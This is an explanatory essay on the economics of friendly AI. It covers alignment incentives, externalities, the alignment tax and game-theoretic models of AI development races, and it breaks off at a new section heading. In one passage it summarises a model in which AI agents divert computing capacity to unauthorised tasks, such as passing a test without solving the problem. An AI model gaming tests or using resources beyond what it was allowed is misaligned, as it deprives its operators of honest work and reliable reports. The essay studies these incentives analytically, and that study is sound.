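# Economic perspectives on friendly AI and the incentives to build it

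## What friendly AI means to an economist

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An early introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes a system whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". Computer scientists have mostly treated this as an engineering problem, while economists ask whether the people who build, fund, sell and buy AI have an incentive to make it friendly, and what could create one if they don't. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges" for research, alongside older concerns such as growth and the distribution of income.

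The founding text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), already raised the incentive problem. It defined friendliness by a system's behaviour rather than by any particular internal design, and applied the standard to any AI able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far it surpassed human ability. Most of the document concerns design, but a short passage compares a nonprofit laboratory with a commercial one. A nonprofit can work on safeguards long before it needs them. Researchers in a company may not be free to spend that much time or money, so Yudkowsky advised them to build the tenth of the friendliness content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. He added that a company might not even want a very scrupulous system, because its data-mining software might then argue with the chief executive about layoffs.

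In 2014, a MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and "alignment" has since become the usual word. Who chose it is unclear. In the online thread *when was the term ai alignment coined*, someone recalls that Yudkowsky credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but Russell denied it when a contributor asked him. As the word spread, it took on different meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes several in current use, including one in which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, which makes alignment hard to tell apart from ordinary competence. A definition broad enough for most of these usages is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that some person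 or group wants it to pursue. This definition leaves open who that person or group is, which matters most to an economist.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022) define two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others. It is socially aligned when it pursues goals consistent with the welfare of everyone it affects. They define the operator as a single entity that creates, runs and controls the system. In practice, two companies often share these roles. A developer trains the AI model, and a deployer builds a product or service on it.

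Direct alignment can fail at several points. The operator may not know what she wants, may describe it too narrowly, or may fail to convey it to the machine. The machine may also turn a correctly conveyed goal into the wrong actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's hypothetical examples, an operator named Ted wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program's decisions are still biased because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. Since the program fails to do what Ted wanted, he has good reason to pay for a repair.

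Korinek and Balwit's other operator, Mark, is closer to what worries economists. He builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version of the story, the polarisation dismays Mark, and the failure is one of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the other, he finds out and carries on, so the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The two versions differ only in Mark's attitude to the polarisation, so inspecting the code could not tell them apart, and better engineering would not help in the second.

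This is the reason to expect a market to supply direct alignment more readily than social alignment. Drivers readily pay for good brakes but are less eager to pay extra for a cleaner exhaust. Korinek and Balwit think that for the creator of an AI system social alignment "may be an afterthought". This claim is only about what operators want, and they may not get a directly aligned system even if they want one.

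The evidence is mixed on how far companies neglect harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. It also notes that developers' published safety frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. The victims of both often never bought the product. But many of the same frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, whose victims would also mostly be outsiders. Companies evidently don't ignore all harm to outsiders, though sales alone can't explain which harms they address.

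### A system that earns 10 and costs 15

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose an AI system earns its operator 10 and costs bystanders 15, in any unit of money. A self-interested operator would run the system because it bears none of the bystanders' cost. Economists compare market outcomes with the choices of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare. The planner would not run the system, because the cost to bystanders exceeds the operator's gain. If a government charged the operator 15 for running the system, the operator would lose 5 and would switch it off out of self-interest.

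Any charge above 10 would have done that, but a charge of exactly 15, the size of the harm, also gives the right result for other systems that do the same harm. If the operator's gain is *b*, the harm is *h* and the charge is *t*, the planner runs a system when *b* − *h* > 0, and the operator runs it when *b* − *t* > 0. The two tests agree for every possible *b* when *t* equals *h*. A system that earned 20 and did harm of 15 would pass both tests and leave society 5 better off, which a ban would prevent. With a charge of 11, an operator would run a system that earned 12 and did harm of 15, which would leave society 3 worse off.

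Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, lists the charge as a standard remedy, along with subsidies for helpful activities, limits on the quantity of harmful ones and tradable permits. All of them require a political decision about how to value the harm.

A charge can also change what the operator builds. Suppose the operator could spend 4 to make the system safer, reducing bystanders' losses from 15 to 3. With no charge, the operator earns 10 from the original and 6 from the safer version, so it keeps the original. With a charge equal to the harm, it would lose 5 on the original but earn 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 on the safer version, so it builds the safer version, as the planner would.

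The 4 in this example is an alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a system aligned. Measuring it requires a fixed standard of safety, because a developer with a low standard will give up little. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the tax as the capability a model loses in reaching a stated safety target. The tax can also be negative, in which case a profit-seeking developer would align the system even without a charge. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems built to follow the law, calls it an "alignment subsidy" when alignment improves performance, and treats whether it does so as an open empirical question.

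An operator who cared about the bystanders as much as about itself would turn down the 10 without being made to. But Korinek objects that people differ in their scruples, and the business opportunity passes to whoever has the fewest. He attributes the term for this, "comparative advantage in immorality", to "cynical economists". The problem closely resembles the race between developers, in which each one cuts back on caution for fear of losing to the others.

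### What the planner would have to know

Arriving at the 15 in the example required hard decisions about whose losses to count and how to add them up. Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark for doing this perfectly, which they call ideal social alignment. It assumes that society has a complete ranking of every choice the AI system might face, and that society itself creates, operates and controls the system. Since society is then the operator, social alignment becomes a problem of direct alignment.

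Economists usually write such a ranking as a social welfare function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. A utilitarian function adds up everybody's utility with equal weight. A Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. The choice between them matters even in a simple case like the earlier system, which earns its operator 20 and costs bystanders 15. A planner who adds up money would approve it, even if the operator kept the whole 20. A Rawlsian planner would reject it if the bystanders included the poorest people in society, unless the proceeds of the charge compensated them.

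People's preferences may not combine into a complete ranking. Suppose three people vote on options A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting can't rank the three options. Condorcet noticed this in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one person dictate the result.

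Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard. Almost everyone may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about how B and C compare. That agreement gives a partial ranking, and they call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict it. Under this definition, some externalities don't count as misalignment. When a company's AI takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers a real loss, but society has agreed to permit competition, so the system may still be aligned. Larger groups agree on less, so their rankings cover fewer choices, though Korinek and Balwit expect nearly everyone in the world to agree on a few things, such as avoiding human extinction. The definition is therefore clearest for the gravest harms and offers little guidance on contested ones, such as how many jobs a useful system should be allowed to displace, and a good deal of the money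 in AI probably depends on the contested ones.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tries to compute the planner's answer. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs, largely sidesteps the question of how to combine differing preferences. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome, finding the best system becomes a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve easily. The planner can then maximise total welfare subject to limits, such as a cap on the harm to any individual or group. The paper illustrates the method with real human preferences over kidney allocation, food donations and chatbot responses, among other things. Unlike Arrow's theorem, the method assumes that different people's gains and losses can be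 measured on a single scale.

### Why the bystanders do not simply pay

Even without a government, the bystanders in the example could pay the operator to switch the system off. They lose 15 and the operator gains only 10, so a payment of 12 would leave everyone better off. If there are fifteen bystanders, each losing 1, each could offer 0.8. But a bystander who keeps the 0.8 still gets the benefit, because the other fourteen are offering 11.2, which is more than 10. The switch-off is a public good, because nobody can exclude the people who didn't pay for it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

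An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. All fifteen paying is not an equilibrium, since any one of them would gain by stopping. Nobody paying is an equilibrium, because a lone offer of 0.8 would not move the operator. Exactly thirteen paying is also an equilibrium, because their combined 10.4 is just enough and the deal collapses if any of them pulls out. So one situation can have several equilibria, and some can be worse for every participant than others. Fifteen neighbours might manage to settle on thirteen payers, but the millions of people whom a widely used AI system affects, many of them unaware of it, almost certainly would not manage a similar arrangement.

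Safety measures with widely shared benefits run into the same difficulty. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. It contrasts a planner, who would fund public goods that help people verify what AI systems do, with private companies, which count the immediate benefits of deployment and leave the risk of misalignment to society.

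*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that a market with externalities does not always build too much AI. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Each owner loses income when this happens. More diversion across the economy also raises the probability of a loss that hits everyone, but each investor treats that probability as given. The economy can settle into an equilibrium with little diversion or one with a lot.

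Pinter finds that, with a single sector and under certain conditions, a planner could raise human welfare by slightly cutting everyone's AI capacity. But he also constructs a two-sector example in which the planner would expand capacity in one sector, because the resulting change in prices draws AI in the other sector back to useful work. Externalities can also be positive. Korinek and Balwit mention tools for scientific discovery, whose benefits to society may far exceed what their developers earn. An externality is good evidence that the market produces the wrong amount, but whether that amount is too much or too little depends on the case.

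### Delegation and deterrence

A principal delegates a task to an agent, which has information or goals of its own. A standard example is an employer and a worker. Economists normally take the worker's goals as fixed and look for a contract that makes it worthwhile for the worker to do what the employer wants but cannot observe. Korinek and Balwit note that with AI, the principal can also shape the agent's goals directly. They think this difference between human and AI agents is less sharp than it looks, since parents and military leaders also try to instil goals, and programmers often have to work around software they can't rebuild. In both settings, there is little point in delegating unless the agent has some discretion, which a misaligned agent can abuse. An AI system can be the agent of a company, and the company can in turn be seen as an agent of society.

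Society's hold over the company is weaker than the charge of 15 made it look. A charge presumes that someone can see the harm and measure it. Where harm is easy to hide, the law relies on penalties for the cases that come to light, and deterrence depends on the odds. A penalty deters when its size times the chance of detection exceeds the gain. In symbols, with *F* for the penalty, *p* for the chance of detection and *g* for the gain, the condition is *p* × *F* > *g*. For the operator who gains 10, a fine of 15 is enough if detection is certain. If the chance is one in two, the expected fine is only 7.5 and the operator runs the system anyway. The fine would then have to exceed 20, and at a chance of one in ten it would have to exceed 100. (This assumes an operator that cares only about average outcomes. One that dislikes gambles would need less deterring.)

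Detection is a weakness here because, as Korinek and Balwit observe, operators may not know what harm their own systems do and may have too little incentive to find out. They suggest AI impact assessments modelled on the environmental studies done before a highway or an airport is built. Such assessments would raise *p* in the deterrence condition, which is valuable because *F* is limited in practice to what a company can pay.

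### Three separate questions

Arguments about incentives and friendly AI often conflate separate questions. One is what developers have reason to build, which depends on costs, customers, rivals and penalties. An economist can answer that question without judging what would be good.

Another question is what an AI system has reason to do once it is running. Here the system is the agent, and its conduct depends on the goals training produced, which its developer may not know, and on its opportunities to act on them. A company can have every incentive to build an aligned system and still fail, just as Ted wanted a fair screening program and got a biased one.

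Deciding what society should want requires value judgements about how much risk to accept for how much benefit and whose losses count. Data on company behaviour cannot provide these judgements. Even if a planner would delay a dangerous system by a year, that conclusion gives the company that owns it no reason to wait.

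## Races in which caution costs speed

A company that delays a system to make it safer may lose to a rival that doesn't. For decades, economists have studied contests to be first, mostly as patent races, and recent models of AI competition such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) build on that work. In these models, competitors can gain speed by giving up safety, and a failure can hurt everyone, including those who lost the race.

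### How a close rival drives down safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each increase in safety reduces its speed by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

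A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's win. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, since it would lose the prize in a disaster. But then the rival could win by cutting corners. The leader would have to cut some corners too to stay ahead, which would tempt the rival to cut more, and so on. The process stops when the rival would rather lose than take any more risk.

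The paper gives the stopping point without a derivation, but it takes only a few lines. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the rival has to make up the gap of Δ, so its own safety level must be slightly below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of success, and therefore its payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The rival therefore gives up when

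*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader has no reason to go lower, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2, and it would gain nothing by doing so because losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the rival could have won with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

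The race leaves both teams worse off than an agreement would. If both committed to complete safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and a rival with enmity of 0.5 would get 0.5. In the race they get 0.4 and 0.2. But complete safety isn't an equilibrium, because the rival could break the agreement and win with a safety level just under 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They summarize this advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." A windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share extreme profits, might have a similar effect by making it less bad to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses this model to study such a clause.

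The model simplifies the race in several ways. The teams choose once and can't react to events, the higher score wins with certainty, and only the winner's AI can do damage. Safety never makes a product more attractive, so the alignment tax is always positive. Later papers changed several of these assumptions, and some of the conclusions changed as a result.

### More teams and more information

The lead of 0.2 was an example. In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. A team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions, so a large *µ* means capability matters more than dropping precautions. When *µ* is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

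Armstrong and colleagues compare three assumptions about what the teams know. If the teams know nothing, even about their own capability, they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so teams choose a lower safety level when there are more of them.

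If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones mostly don't. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, as in the two-team example. Working out the paper's formulas with enmity of 1 gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
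| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually increase the risk. The exception is in the fourth column, where going from two teams to five reduces it from 1.3% to 0.5% when *µ* is 10. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors raise the risk. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

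Surprisingly, knowledge can increase the risk. With two teams and *µ* = 2, the risk rises from zero to 42% as the teams learn about themselves and each other. When enmity and *µ* are both low, public information can be safer than private information, but ignorance is always at least as safe as either. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test scores for every new model are much less ignorant, though they may still hide what their unreleased models can do.

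Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the result depends heavily on the higher score always winning. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and they add luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

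When states learn how close their rivals are, those that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the larger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. In their historical example, the US government pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

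It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when success requires searching through many ideas. AI development involves both iteration and search. A company that scales up a known method can predict its progress fairly well, but a rival may find a better method.

They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then partly a public good. A state that takes precautions slows only itself, while the other state shares the benefit.

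### Cheaper compute and targeted subsidies

So far each team's capability has been fixed. Real developers get much of their capability by buying computing power, or compute, and a government or a cloud provider can influence its price. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask whether cheaper compute makes a race safer. In their model, each developer decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance.

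If a developer spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it gets

performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

Here *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of a safe outcome. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a steep alignment tax, while a negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier to achieve.

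Suppose that cheaper compute leads a developer to buy four times as much for both performance and safety, and that α and β are both 0.5. Performance doubles. The extra safety spending would double the odds of a safe outcome if performance stayed the same, but higher performance lowers them. If θ is 2, the odds fall by half overall, and a 90% chance of a safe outcome becomes 82%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 40% and the chance becomes 93%. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel and the chance stays at 90%.

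Multiplying all spending by *k* multiplies safety by *k*^(α − θβ), so safety falls when θ exceeds α/β. Developers can also change how they split their compute when its price changes, but Jensen and colleagues find that, for two identical developers, a higher price still makes the race safer exactly when θ > α/β. A tax on compute could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The paper mentions one piece of evidence, a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and others in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models got larger. But harmlessness in a chatbot may be a poor guide to the safety of much more powerful systems.

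A government could also subsidise compute for only one of the two developers. A large enough subsidy makes the race as safe as the government wants, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This works only because the size of the prize is fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, a developer without serious rivals might still use its subsidised compute to improve performance.

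Smaller subsidies can backfire. Suppose one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance. When θ is fairly high, subsidising this stronger developer is usually better than subsidising the weaker one, because it widens the gap and takes some pressure off the leader. Subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap, and both cut corners on safety. At very high values of θ, the best policy in the paper's illustration is to subsidise neither. When θ is low enough, subsidising the weaker developer can be the better choice, because both developers are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.

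Subsidising the more careful developer only sometimes makes a race safer. Jensen and colleagues first define the careful developer as the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. If the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one is safer. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, it can be worse than subsidising the other. In a second definition, the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Here it is often better to subsidise the careless one, because a careless developer that falls behind will sacrifice more safety to catch up than a careful one would.

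Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer rather than proving them mathematically. They computed the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. The results are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that helping the "good" company makes everyone safer.

### Evolutionary models and when regulation helps

All of these models assume that competitors can work out their best choice. The Anh Han, a researcher at Teesside University, and his colleagues study AI races with evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require this. In their models, each company in a population follows a simple rule, such as "always develop safely". Occasionally, a company compares its payoff with another's, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the company is to copy its rule. Companies also sometimes switch rules at random.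 The models predict which rules will be common in the long run.

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts concluded in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) that private and social interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, so regulating in every case could do harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a version of the race with numbers simple enough to show why.

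Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each company also earns 1 per round if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie.

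However, a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned. The probability of this is a maximum risk *r* multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. Two companies that always play Safe can expect 59 each, which is half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds. Two that always play Unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *r*) each. A company that always plays Unsafe against one that always plays Safe can expect 121.6 × (1 − *r*), and its opponent gets 5.4.

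When *r* is below 13%, two Unsafe companies do better than two Safe ones, so a rule that forced them to play Safe would slow them down and make them poorer. Regulation helps most when *r* is between 13% and about 51%, because both companies would be better off if both played Safe, but each gains by playing Unsafe whatever the other does. Between about 51% and 92%, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria. A rule could move companies to the better one, and they would then have no reason to leave it. Above 92%, a rule is unnecessary because a company would rather play Safe and lose than play Unsafe and probably forfeit everything.

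These figures count only what the companies gain and lose. If a setback also hurt bystanders, regulation would be worthwhile at lower risks, possibly even below 13%. The figures also apply only to companies that never change their behaviour. A company that plays Unsafe once and then copies its opponent will finish half a step ahead of one that always plays Safe, at very little risk. So once companies can respond to each other, always playing Safe isn't an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels that Fernández Domingos and Han examine.

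Han and colleagues (2021) compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, both can reduce risk, but only taxes can lead to overregulation and a harmful loss of innovation. Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) proposed voluntary safety commitments to avoid that problem. All of this assumes a government that can regulate every competitor, and Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may hold back on regulation to help their own companies win.

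### An experiment with human players

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which people played this game for money. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told them they represented companies in a technological race. The prize of 100 units was worth £2. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

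The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. One was that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Another was that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants played Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their gamble choices did not predict how often they did so.

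The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group is weak evidence that risk matters, because it is only just statistically significant and isn't significant in the analyses that account for other characteristics of the players. (The caption of one figure in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) The groups also differed in where their members came from, with about 69% of the 10% group from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

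The clearest finding was that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, though this came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. In the main analyses, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 2.4. This fits the theory that corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to another. But in the preregistered model, the factor was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That model allows each pair to have its own tendency to play Unsafe, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

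The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Leaving out a player's first choice in the game made it insignificant (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that players who are behind feel pressure to take risks, though they may well do so.

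Playing an online game for a few pounds is also very different from making decisions at an AI company. The biggest difference is probably that the risk in the game is private. A setback costs the winner its earnings and does nothing to the loser, so a player can avoid all danger by staying slightly behind. Staying behind would not protect anyone from a catastrophe. Language models may also play differently from people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has them play the same game, with two companies and with more, and reports that they follow more extreme policies than people do.

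### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If the description is right, promises to slow down are worthless without enforcement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the description is wrong because it ignores how a shared catastrophe would change the payoffs.

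The essay considers two sides that can each race or pause. If both pause, nothing happens and both get 0. If only one races, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever wins then loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9. One side's average payoffs are then:

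| This side's choice | Other side's choice | Payoff if *q* = 5% | Payoff if *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Pause | 0.5 | −1 |
| Pause | Race | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Race | Race | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the other side does, so both sides end up at −0.45 when they could have had 0. At 20%, a side should pause if it expects the other to pause, because racing alone would leave it 1 worse off, but it should still race if it expects the other to race. Both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which they pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

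The game changes when racing alone stops being worthwhile, which happens when the chance of catastrophe, *q*, exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a threshold of 50% or more only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

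This correction is sound, but it helps only if both sides believe that the risk is above the threshold. If one side believes that *q* is 5%, it will race whatever the other does, and the other side's best reply is then to race as well, even if it believes that *q* is 20%. The threshold also depends on what people hope to gain. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an individual decision-maker might see advanced AI as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make winning worth a great deal.

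Even where both equilibria exist, each side needs to be confident that the other will pause. At 20%, a side loses 2.6 if it pauses alone and 1.8 if both race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions for this the "suicide region".

*Racing to the Precipice* tests the argument with a race in which a disaster is shared, leaving every team with 0. The teams still cut corners, for two reasons. First, they have more than two options, so a team close behind the leader can overtake it and win the whole prize by accepting only slightly more risk. Second, a disaster in the model is no worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates.

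A worse catastrophe makes competitors more careful, as the essay suggests, but a close enough race remains dangerous. If a disaster is worth −9 to everyone instead of 0, repeating the earlier derivation gives a safety level of 10Δ/*e* instead of Δ/*e*. The race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, which had a 60% risk of disaster, becomes completely safe. If the lead is only 0.02, the risk is 60% again.

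*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the most thorough test, because the firms in its model can watch each other and respond. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

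Advancing raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival is also doing it less harm. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on how these two losses compare with the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster. If the hazard is below the smaller loss, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is above the larger one, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing isn't. None of these cases is a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is low, two firms that start level with each other and with safety research both earn more by racing than by pacing, so neither wants a slowdown. The middle case resembles a stag hunt.

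In one example with moderate risk, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. That tiny difference is enough to keep the race going. The leader would do better to slow down if the rival would then slow down too.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. But the model also assumes that both firms know the risk. Pacing depends on the starting point too. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose so much profit by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, although even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

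Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret for a while before releasing them. When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress lets each one check that the other is still holding back. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay gives a firm that cheats more time to build a lead before its rival finds out. Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect in a race where teams choose only once, because learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners.

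## Why firms and investors fund AI they think could be catastrophic

The firms in these race models already have the money to build AI. In reality, someone has to supply that money, and an investor who would die in the catastrophe like everyone else seems to have a strong reason to refuse.

The economist James Miller explains why that reason may be weak in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a 2012 book chapter. He imagines a company that tries to build AGI and considers three possible outcomes. The company could fail, and its investors would lose their money. It could succeed and make them enormously rich. Or it could cause a "foom" (Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence) that leaves money worthless, because AI has made everything plentiful, because the new world doesn't use money, or because everybody is dead.

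### An investment that pays whenever money still matters

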